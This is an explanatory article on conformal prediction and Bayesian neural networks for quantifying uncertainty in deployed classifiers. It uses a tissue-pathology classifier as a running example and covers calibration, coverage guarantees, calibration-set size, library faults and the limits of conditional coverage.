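# Conformal Prediction and Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty in Deployed Machine Learning Models

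## What a model's confidence does and does not tell you

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how reliable predictions are. A deployed model returns an answer for every input, and most models attach a number that looks like a probability. Two research traditions try to give users something more dependable. Conformal prediction replaces a trained model's single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the true one at a rate the user chooses in advance. Bayesian methods, including Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes, keep many models that fit the data and estimate uncertainty from how much their predictions differ.

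The running example here is a classifier that labels microscope images of tissue as normal, benign (abnormal but harmless) or cancer. The classifier and its numbers are invented, but similar systems exist. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) describe one they built for prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as its training data, it made 14 errors in detecting cancer, 10 of which were cancers it labelled benign. A pathologist could not identify those 10 from the labels alone.

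### From an image to three numbers

The network first turns the image into one score per class, say 1.70 for normal, 1.25 for benign and 0 for cancer. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Here the exponentials are about 5.47, 3.49 and 1, which sum to 9.96, so the output is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). The label is "normal" and the confidence is 0.55.

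The 0.55 confidence in "normal" may differ from the true frequency of normal images among all images like this one. Training does push the confidence toward that frequency. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. But real networks have limited data and enough parameters to fit nearly all of it. Once a network labels every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by making its scores larger. Doubling the three scores above keeps their ranking the same but raises the confidence in "normal" from 0.55 to 0.69. This is why Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat softmax outputs as a heuristic with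 no guarantee.

Suppose a classifier trained only on prostate tissue is given a piece of bladder tissue. Its three outputs must sum to 1, and there is no fourth output for "none of these". *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model with a fixed list of diagnoses has to pick one of them even for the wrong anatomy. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of (0, 0, 4.2) give cancer 0.97, and so do scores of (−10, −10, −5.8), where every class matches badly. The 0.97 means that cancer scored 4.2 units higher than each of the other two labels, which can happen even when none of the three fits the tissue.

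Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, deliberately produced errors of this sort. Stray tissue from another patient appears on up to 3% of pathology slides, so they digitally added patches of foreign tissue to slides and reran their models. Their prostate cancer detector had a baseline accuracy of 0.923. When they added selected bladder patches totalling 0.033 square millimetres, its false positive rate reached 97%. The study reported these wrong answers but not the softmax values behind them. The bladder sample came from a low-grade tumour, so the detector may have responded to tumour-like features, but a cancer diagnosis for a cancer-free prostate is still wrong.

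Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. ReLU is a common activation that passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. A network that uses it divides the input space into finitely many regions and is a linear function plus a constant on each. An input moving in a fixed direction eventually enters a last region and stays there, so the scores then change linearly and the gaps between them keep growing. For example, if the scores at distance α are 2α, 1.5α and α, the top confidence is 0.51 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 10. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a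 minimum and a maximum. The bladder example therefore rests on the softmax argument and the experiments. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a construction with an extra class that provably prevents confidence from tending to 1 far from the training data.

### Calibration, accuracy and coverage

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the cases to which it gives 80%, 80% are correct. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, distinguish two versions. The full version requires every output vector to match the frequencies of all the classes. The more common one, top-label calibration, looks only at the winning label:

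$$\mathbb{P}(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If 60 predictions with confidence 0.9 are right 80% of the time and 40 with confidence 0.6 are right 60% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

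Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Coverage is the probability that a prediction set, which is a set of labels returned in place of a single answer, contains the true label. To see how the two can differ, suppose a user wants 90% coverage on 1,000 images, of which 600 are normal, 300 are benign and 100 show cancer. The user forms each set by adding labels, from most to least probable, until their probabilities total at least 0.90.

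| Model | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Prediction set | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for every image | 60% | Yes | {normal, benign} | 90% |
| Right on 85% of images, confidence always 0.99 | 85% | No | The top label | 85% |
| The same 85% model, ignoring the rule and returning all labels | 85% | No | {normal, benign, cancer} | 100% |

The model in the top row does not use the image. It is perfectly calibrated and reaches its coverage target, but it misses every cancer. The 85% model is a far more useful classifier, but prediction sets built by trusting its 0.99 confidence will fall short of the coverage target. Including every label in each set would fix the coverage but make the sets useless.

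In real networks too, the more accurate model can be the worse calibrated one. On ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, Hekler and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt network was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an error of 0.038. Earlier studies had mostly found overconfidence, but ConvNeXt and its contemporaries were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. The ImageNet results do not carry over to tissue images. On four medical datasets, the team found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation.

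*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested two models that read an image and write their answer and confidence as text. On patches of colorectal tissue, they were right 31 to 41% of the time. With one prompt, the medical model, MedGemma, labelled 90% of the normal mucosa patches in a pilot sample as smooth muscle, at a stated confidence of 0.95. A written confidence differs from a softmax output, but a user would read both the same way.

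### Three questions about one input

A pathologist who sees a confidence of 0.55 might want to know whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong, whether the case is ambiguous, or whether the image is unlike anything in the training data. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a classifier labels a biopsy benign with 0.80 confidence, but one corner of the image contains a small patch of ordinary cancer. Any pathologist who looked there would recognize it, and the training set contains many similar cases. If the model is calibrated, about one in five of its answers at 0.80 confidence is wrong, but nothing identifies this image as one of them.

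Another image shows cells on the border between benign and cancerous, and the output is (0.04, 0.49, 0.47). Competent pathologists would disagree about it. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* describes the Bethesda system for reporting cervical smears, which has official categories for such cases, including atypical cells of unknown significance and atypical cells where a high-grade lesion cannot be ruled out. An almost even split is a better answer for this image than a more confident one.

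The bladder tissue was an unfamiliar input, so the model's confidence should have been low, but it gave 0.97 for cancer. *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (2022) measured how often this happens with a model that separates two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The test used 4,015 tumours from other organs that were neither type, so neither label could be correct. Even with an added uncertainty estimate and a threshold on it, the model gave 862 of them (about 21%) a high-confidence lung cancer label.

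However, a model can still classify unfamiliar inputs correctly. In the same study, a lung model without the uncertainty estimate correctly labelled 98.6% of 700 squamous cancers of the cervix, oesophagus, and head and neck as squamous. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar input. An input is semantically out-of-distribution if its true label is not on the model's list, such as a rare carcinoma that the training set left out. It is covariate out-of-distribution if the label is on the list but the image looks different, for example because of another stain. Oh et al. argue that a detector should flag every semantic case but only the misclassified covariate cases, since flagging the rest would penalise a model for generalising well. That seems right for a clinic, where every needless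 flag takes up a pathologist's time.

### Which data the numbers refer to

Calibration and coverage are always relative to a source of data, so it is important to distinguish training, calibration and deployment data. Training data are the labelled examples used to fit the network's weights. Calibration data are labelled examples kept out of training, which conformal prediction uses to set its threshold. Deployment data are the inputs the model receives in use, normally without labels. Olsson and colleagues trained their network on 6,951 biopsies and used another 837 for calibration. To imitate deployment at another site, they tested on 1,220 biopsies from a hospital in Stavanger with its own laboratory and scanner.

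The assumption that links calibration data to deployment data is exchangeability: the order of the examples carries no information. Formally, for every reordering π of n examples,

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, z_{\pi(n)})$$

Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent, so exchangeability is the weaker requirement. If 837 calibration biopsies and one new biopsy are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank in difficulty among the 838, and the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction depends on this. Slides filed by date are not exchangeable if the laboratory changed its stain halfway through the year.

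A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and calibrated on and the data it is used on. The shift can be barely visible. Olsson and colleagues digitised the same 449 slides on two scanners, so that only the scanner differed. When they trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from the other, the error rate exceeded what the conformal method was supposed to allow.

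### Two kinds of doubt

Bayesian methods start with a prior, the probabilities assigned to possible models before seeing the data, and update it to a posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a given model.

Suppose there are two candidate models, each with a prior probability of 0.5. For a certain tissue pattern, model A gives a 0.8 chance of cancer and model B gives 0.2. Three patients with the pattern all turn out to have cancer. The likelihoods are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.2³ = 0.008, so the posterior is 0.985 for A and 0.015 for B. The prediction for the next patient is the average of the two models' predictions, weighted by these posteriors, which is 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2 ≈ 0.79. That average is the posterior predictive distribution. A Bayesian neural network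 does the same with all possible settings of its weights in place of two models.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even if one knew the true model. If A is true, for example, one patient in five with this pattern still has no cancer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is true, and it shrinks as data arrive. Before the three patients, the averaged prediction for this pattern was 0.5. It would also be 0.5 for a second pattern to which both models give 0.5. More patients would probably resolve the models' disagreement about the first pattern, but they would not reduce the uncertainty about the second. An ordinary network has a single setting of its weights, so there is no disagreement to inspect, and its softmax output cannot distinguish the two cases.

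The borderline image above is mainly a case of aleatoric uncertainty, and the bladder tissue should be a case of epistemic uncertainty. The split depends on the model and its inputs. A second stain, for example, might resolve the borderline image. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore calls the division a modelling convention. This is one of several disputes around the word "epistemic".

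### Where the two traditions come from

Gillis and Trappenberg trace the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to David MacKay, who published a practical framework in 1992, and Radford Neal, who in 1995 drew sets of weights from the posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method from physics. Conformal prediction grew out of the question of what it means for a finite sequence to look random, which Vladimir Vovk had studied as a student of Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow. According to the history in Angelopoulos and Bates, Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published the first paper in 1998. A version that needs less computation because it fits the model only once followed in 2002, and in 2005 Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random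 World*.

If calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, conformal prediction produces sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, for any underlying model, however poor. That rate is an average over both the calibration data and the deployment data.

Bayesian methods are meant to give a prediction for each input that is less certain where the data are consistent with several explanations. This depends on a prior and a family of models that suit the problem. For neural networks, it also depends on a good approximation of the posterior, because nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of practical size.

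## The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction

The most common version of conformal prediction is split conformal prediction. It runs a trained model on the calibration data and measures how badly the outputs fit the true answers. These measurements determine which answers go into the prediction set for a new input.

### The procedure

The user first chooses a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer y fits the input x according to the model. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the softmax probability of the label. A label with probability 0.93 then scores 0.07, and a label with probability 0.04 scores 0.96. The user also chooses the miscoverage level α, for example 0.1 for 90% coverage. There are three steps:

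1. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its true label.
2. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a laboratory has 19 calibration images for the tissue classifier and wants 90% coverage. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. The sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.61, 0.72 and 0.88. The 18th score is 0.72, so the prediction set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.28.

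| New image | Normal | Benign | Cancer | Prediction set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | {normal} |
| Ambiguous | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.47 | {benign, cancer} |
| Hard | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | {normal, benign, cancer} |

The threshold depends on how the model performed on labelled images, so it compensates for overconfidence. If the classifier had given several true labels a probability near zero, the 18th score might have been 0.97. Every label with a probability of 0.03 or more would then enter the set, and even the clear image would get {normal, benign}. With a very good classifier, the 18th score might instead be 0.40. A label would then need a probability of at least 0.60, and the ambiguous image would get an empty set. An empty set always misses the true label, but the 10% allowance already includes such misses. A user who wants to avoid empty sets can add the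 most probable label to them, which cannot lower coverage.

The same steps work for numerical outputs. If a model predicts the diameter of a tumour, the score can be the absolute difference between the predicted and the true diameter. With a threshold of 4 mm, a prediction of 11 mm becomes the interval from 7 to 15 mm.

With only 8 calibration images, k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9. There is no 9th smallest score, so the threshold is infinite and every image gets all three labels. Using the largest of the 8 scores as the threshold would give slightly too little coverage. A new image is equally likely to take any of the 9 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 9 chance of scoring worse than all the calibration images, and coverage would be 8/9, or 88.9%, instead of 90%. A finite threshold needs at least 9 calibration examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

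### The proof and its premises

Angelopoulos and Bates give a short proof that the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. The argument runs as follows:

1. The user fixed the score function, including the model inside it, without using the calibration data.
2. The n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable.
3. The same fixed function turns each example into its score, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.
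4. The new example's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, if there are no ties.
5. The set contains the true answer exactly when that answer's score is at most the threshold, which happens exactly when its rank is k or lower. The probability of this is

$$\frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

In the tissue example this is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1), so without ties the coverage is also never much above the target, and ties can only raise the coverage.

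The guarantee assumes that the score is fixed, so the training images cannot be used for calibration. Their scores are close to 0, and a threshold based on them would exclude the true labels of many new images. Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026), in *Approximating full conformal prediction*, simulated this mistake with regression models fitted to 100 training points. As they raised the number of input variables from 20 towards 100, which made overfitting worse, coverage fell far below the 90% target. The same assumption also rules out trying several scores on the calibration set and keeping the one that gives the smallest sets.

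The coverage guarantee places no restriction on the training data. Hulsman (2022) points out in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that this data may come from a different distribution than the calibration and test data. A laboratory can therefore take a classifier trained at another hospital and calibrate it on its own images.

Exchangeability rules out changes such as a new scanner, but also some less obvious choices in assembling the calibration set. Suppose the laboratory keeps only images on which two pathologists agreed, because those labels are the most trustworthy. These images are probably easier than the ones the classifier will be used on, so their scores will be too low. Taking all 19 images from two patients is also a problem, since images from one patient resemble each other more than they resemble the next patient's.

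The proof does not assume an accurate score, so the guarantee holds even for a score that ignores the image. Suppose the laboratory scores every combination of image and label with a random number between 0 and 1. The 18th smallest of 19 such numbers is 0.9 on average, so each label, including the true one, enters the set with probability 0.9. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the average set contains 2.7 of the three labels, and the sets leave out cancer as often for images of cancer as for images of normal tissue.

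The sets are useful when the score ranks right answers below wrong ones. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore call the choice of score an important engineering decision, and researchers have designed scores that adapt better to the difficulty of each input.

### What the 90% is an average over

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. If 1,000 laboratories each drew their own 19 calibration images, computed a threshold and applied it to one new image, about 900 of the prediction sets would contain the true label. This does not mean that a particular image has a 90% chance of a correct set, or that every group of patients gets 90% coverage.

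An individual laboratory's coverage over the years can also differ from the guaranteed 90%. A real laboratory usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients, so its long-run coverage is fixed by which 19 images it happened to draw. If those images were unusually easy, the threshold will be too low for all of those patients.

The distribution of that number is known exactly when the examples are independent draws from one source and the scores are continuous. Let F(t) be the probability that a new example scores at most t. The long-run coverage with a threshold of t is then F(t). Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the data. The coverage of the laboratory's threshold is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

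$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

With n = 19, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its mean is 18/20 = 0.9, as the theorem requires, but the distribution is wide. Coverage falls below 80% when at least 18 of the 19 uniform numbers are below 0.8, which has probability 19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.083. So about 8% of laboratories that calibrate on 19 images will miss the true label more than twice as often as intended. Hulsman proved that if scores can tie, coverage is at least as good as the Beta distribution implies.

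The table gives the same calculation for several sizes of calibration set, at a target of 90%.

| Calibration examples | Score used as threshold | Chance that coverage is under 85% | Coverage that 90% of calibrations exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10th smallest | 20% | 79% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 20% | 81% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 11% | 85% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 1.5% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | under 0.1% | 89% |

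Going from 10 to 19 calibration examples hardly changes the chance that coverage falls below 85%. With 10 examples, rounding k up raises the average coverage to 10/11, or 90.9%, which offsets the wider spread. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested the coverage guarantee on images of colon tissue. They trained a classifier on 10,000 image patches to tell nine tissue types apart, then calibrated it many times on small separate samples. With samples of 10 and a 90% target, average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but 19% of the samples gave coverage below 85%. With samples of 200, this shortfall disappeared.

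These results agree almost perfectly with the theory. For n = 10, the Beta distribution gives a 0.85¹⁰ = 19.7% chance of coverage below 85%. Kladny and colleagues accept the theorem but object to how people use it. Authors often advertise conformal prediction as valid for calibration sets of any size, and a clinician could conclude that 10 images are enough. The guarantee would describe the clinic's experience only if the clinic repeatedly recalibrated on fresh images, which Kladny and colleagues consider infeasible. That seems right, and labelled images are scarce enough in medicine to make a calibration set of 10 tempting.

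One remedy is a guarantee that holds, with a stated level of confidence, for the calibration set the laboratory actually has. Under such a guarantee, long-run coverage is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Statisticians call a prediction set with this property a tolerance region, an idea that goes back to work by Wilks in 1941. Hulsman gives the threshold as the (n − m)-th smallest score, where m is the largest number for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability ε is m or less with probability at most δ.

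Suppose the laboratory wants 90% coverage with 90% confidence, so that ε and δ are both 0.1. With 200 calibration images, m is 14 and the threshold is the 186th smallest score, where the standard procedure would use the 181st. Average coverage rises from 90.0% to 92.5%, and the prediction sets get somewhat larger. This guarantee requires at least 22 calibration images, because 0.9²² is the first power of 0.9 below 0.1. With only 22, the threshold is the largest score, average coverage is 95.7%, and a single mislabelled image can enlarge every prediction set.

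Kladny and colleagues judge that guarantees of this type become practically useful only for very large calibration sets. This is true if one keeps the standard threshold, with which 19 images guarantee only 81% coverage at 90% confidence (last column of the table). A laboratory with few images can still get the coverage it wants by raising the threshold, but its prediction sets will be larger. Whether larger sets are worse than lower coverage depends on how the harm of a missed diagnosis compares with the work of ruling out an extra label, which falls to a pathologist.

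### Methods that avoid splitting the data

When labels are scarce, splitting them between training and calibration makes the model worse and the coverage more variable. The original version of the method, now called full conformal prediction, needs no split.

To decide whether "benign" belongs in the set for a new image, full conformal prediction adds the image to the training data with the label "benign" and retrains the model. It then scores all n + 1 examples with the retrained model and includes "benign" if the new image's score is at most the k-th smallest of the other n. It repeats this for "normal" and "cancer". The score is no longer fixed in advance, since every example now influences the model. But when the candidate label is the true one, the new image is treated in training like all the others. As long as the training procedure does not depend on the order of the examples, the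 n + 1 scores are still exchangeable, and the same proof gives the same guarantee.

This method requires training the model once for each candidate label of each new image. Three tissue types and 1,000 images require 3,000 rounds of training. If the output is a number, there are infinitely many candidates, and exact computation is possible only for special models.

The jackknife+ is a method for numerical outputs that needs less computation. It trains n models, each with a different one of the n training examples left out, and records each model's absolute error on the example left out. For a new input, subtracting each model's recorded error from its prediction gives n lower ends, and adding it gives n upper ends. With 19 training examples and α = 0.1, the final interval runs from the second smallest lower end to the second largest upper end. CV+ does the same with K models, each trained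 without one of K equal parts of the data.

The jackknife+ has a weaker guarantee of 1 − 2α, so a target of 90% guarantees only 80% coverage. The proof treats the examples as players in a tournament. For each pair of examples, a model is trained without either of them, and the example with the larger error wins the game. With 19 training examples and one new example, the interval can miss the true answer only if the new example wins at least 18 of its 19 games. At most three players can do that, because each can lose only one game, and any four players play six games among themselves, so at least one of them loses twice. By exchangeability, the new example is no more likely than any other to be among these winners, so the probability of a miss is at most 3 in 20. For general n and α, the same counting argument gives a miss rate of at most 2α.

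In practice, the jackknife+ usually covers close to 1 − α. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, asked which of these methods also guarantee good coverage after a single draw of the data, the concern Kladny and colleagues raised about split conformal prediction. They found that the simpler methods do better in this respect.

| Method | Models to train | Guaranteed average coverage at α = 0.1 | Guarantee for most single data sets |
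| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal | 1 | 90% | About 90%, if the calibration set is large |
| Full conformal | One per candidate answer and input | 90% | None without further assumptions |
| Jackknife+ | n | 80% | None without further assumptions |
| CV+ | K, such as 10 | 80% − √(2/n) | About 80%, if each of the K parts is large |

Bian and Barber proved that, if the inputs have a continuous distribution, there is a training algorithm for which full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ have almost 0% coverage on roughly one data set in ten. Average coverage is still 90%, so coverage on the other data sets must be almost 100%. Such an algorithm is artificial, and a model that changes little when one example is added or removed behaves much better. But when the user knows nothing about the model's stability, split conformal prediction gives a stronger guarantee, even though full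 conformal prediction usually gives smaller sets.

Two papers from 2026 try to make full conformal prediction fast enough to be practical. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) worked on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They kept the image features of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and refitted only a linear classifier on top. They estimated that refitting it by gradient descent for every class would still take about 500 seconds per image. A formula that updates the classifier for one added example reduced this to about 0.33 seconds.

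They then reduced the time to about 30 milliseconds by not testing implausible labels. A quick-to-compute conformal set with a miscoverage level of 0.5% first discards labels such as "toaster" for a picture of a husky. Full conformal prediction with a level of 9.5% then tests the rest. Either stage can exclude the true label, but the two levels add up to 10%, so coverage is still at least 90%.

Across 11 data sets, with 50 random calibration samples for each, coverage was at least 89.5% in 81.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. Split conformal prediction reached that level in 77.1% of runs. Average coverage was 90.7% for both, so the difference reflects less variation between runs. The median set was slightly smaller (1.9 labels against 2.1), but the mean was slightly larger (2.3 against 2.2) because difficult images got larger sets. The fast formula estimates one stabilising term from the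 calibration data alone and does not update it for the new image, so it no longer treats the calibration examples and the new image in exactly the same way. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not apply to this combination, although they found negligible differences from exact versions.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues studied such shortcuts for numerical outputs, including testing only a grid of candidate values and updating the model with a single gradient descent step. These shortcuts usually work, but they have no general coverage guarantee, and in the simulations with many input variables they failed as badly as calibrating on the training data. The proposed fix extends the tournament argument by comparing the new example with one training example at a time and applying the same shortcut to both. This restores a coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α for any shortcut.

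On a standard data set of diabetes patients, the repair raised the coverage of the grid method from 88.8% to 90.1% and made the intervals about 2% longer. If the model is stable, slightly enlarging the interval guarantees coverage close to 1 − α. However, the repair multiplies the computation by n, so it helps little with large networks.

### Faults in software

The coverage guarantee holds only for an exact procedure, and small deviations in code can break it. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited thirteen Python and R packages in November 2026 and found about thirty faults. Fifteen of them lower coverage, or weaken a related error bound, without an error message or warning. Manokhin also wrote pyconformal, which competes with most of the audited packages and which the same paper presents as faster and more reliable, so the paper's emphasis should be read with caution. The main faults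 are easy to check, however, because scripts that need only the package concerned reproduce them.

Nearly all the tests used simulated, independent data and fixed models, so a shortfall in coverage could come only from the conformal step. The most striking shortfall was in two forecasting libraries, statsforecast and mlforecast, whose intervals covered about 63% of outcomes at a 90% target under the default settings. Those settings calibrate the intervals on only two past forecast errors, and no finite interval based on two errors can guarantee more than 2/3 coverage.

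They also use the 90th percentile of the errors, interpolated between neighbouring values, instead of the k-th smallest error, which the theorem requires. In the tissue example, the interpolated percentile of the 19 scores is 0.63 instead of 0.72, and coverage would be about 86%. For two errors, the same formula gives 63% coverage, which matches Manokhin's measurement. On three real series (births in the United States, the flow of a Canadian river and electricity demand in Australia), the default intervals covered between 61% and 66% of the observed values. Real forecast errors are not exchangeable, so these last figures are only observed frequencies.

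Other faults violate the proof's assumption that one fixed function scores every example. With one option of TorchCP, a library for deep learning, the most likely class gets a score of 0 during calibration but a score equal to its probability during prediction. The threshold then excludes many top labels that are correct. On a ten-class problem, coverage fell as the classifier improved, from 36% at 82% accuracy to 2.5% at 89% accuracy. In PUNCC, another library, two classification methods limit the number of labels in each set to the number of inputs in the request. Coverage was 45% when users submitted one input at a time, as a clinic might well do.

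The basic split conformal routines of the main libraries passed. The core methods of MAPIE, the most widely used Python package, met their target in 78 of 84 configurations. In the other six, they did not run because there was too little calibration data, which is the safe behavior. TorchCP's standard split predictor covered 89.7% to 89.9% at a 90% target. The faults were in optional settings, newer modules and forecasting methods. A user who needs only a threshold for a classifier can therefore rely on existing code or write the three steps in a few lines.

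Angelopoulos and Bates recommend testing any implementation of conformal prediction on labelled data. The user computes the scores once, splits them at random into calibration and test parts many times, and checks that average coverage is close to the target. A single split can mislead because coverage varies by chance. With 1,000 calibration images and 100 test images, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%, nearly all of it due to the small test set. A result of 86% on one split would therefore be unremarkable, but an average of 86% over many splits of a large data set would point to a fault in the code.

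## Coverage on average and coverage for the case at hand

Suppose a hospital uses the tissue classifier with 90% prediction sets. For 90% of its patients, the sets contain the true label 95% of the time. The other 10% have inflamed tissue, which makes the classifier less accurate, and their sets contain the true label only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so the conformal guarantee holds. But for a patient with inflamed tissue, the set is more likely to leave out the true label than to include it.

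The table splits 1,000 of these invented patients by true diagnosis.

| | Normal | Benign | Cancer | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other tissue | 10 of 560 missed | 15 of 270 missed | 20 of 70 missed | 95% |
| Inflamed tissue | 15 of 40 missed | 15 of 30 missed | 25 of 30 missed | 45% |
| Coverage | 96% | 90% | 55% | 90% |

### Four kinds of coverage

For an input X, a true answer Y and a prediction set C(X), there are four conditions the hospital could ask for:

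- Marginal coverage: $\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$, on average over all patients.
- Group-conditional coverage: $\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G) \ge 1-\alpha$ for each group G on a list, such as patients with inflamed tissue.
- Class-conditional coverage: $\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y) \ge 1-\alpha$ for each true label y, such as cancer.
- Fully conditional coverage: $\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha$ for almost every individual input x.

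All four also average over the draw of the calibration set. The hospital has marginal coverage and none of the others.

Achieving the target coverage in each group does not guarantee it in each class. If the hospital enlarged the sets for inflamed tissue until they missed only 10 of those 100 patients, all 10 could still have cancer, a third of the cancers in the group. Fully conditional coverage implies coverage in every group defined by the input, because a group's coverage is an average over its members, but it does not imply coverage in every class. If 95% of patients with a certain pattern have benign tissue and 5% have cancer, the set {benign} has 95% coverage for that pattern but misses every patient with cancer.

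Marginal coverage limits how much coverage can vary across inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses Markov's inequality to show that at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. At α = 0.1, at least half of all inputs have 80% coverage or more, and at least 80% of inputs have 50% or more. For the tenth of inputs with the lowest coverage, the bound is zero. If patients with inflamed tissue made up a tenth of inputs, the marginal guarantee would hold even if the sets missed all of them and covered everyone else.

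### Why no useful method guarantees coverage for every input

Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014 proved that fully conditional coverage is out of reach without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result and extend it. The theorem has four premises:

1. The method has a finite number of labelled examples.
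2. The guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of the data, however irregular.
3. The inputs are continuous, so no exact input has a positive probability of occurring.
4. Coverage must be at least 1 − α at almost every input.

For numerical outputs, it follows that the prediction interval has infinite expected length at almost every input.

A finite sample cannot rule out a small pocket of unusual cases. Suppose a method uses 1,000 labelled images to predict the tumour diameter in a new image, and a pocket of images around the new one makes up a millionth of the population. The chance that any of the 1,000 images falls in the pocket is about 0.1%. In an ordinary population, diameters inside the pocket resemble those just outside it. An odd population is identical except that diameters inside the pocket are spread evenly between 0 and L millimetres.

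The labelled data almost never distinguish the odd population from the ordinary one, so the method returns practically the same intervals for both. Premise 2 requires 90% coverage in the odd population too, so the intervals must average about 0.9L millimetres in length. L can be arbitrarily large, so the expected length is infinite even if the real population is the ordinary one.

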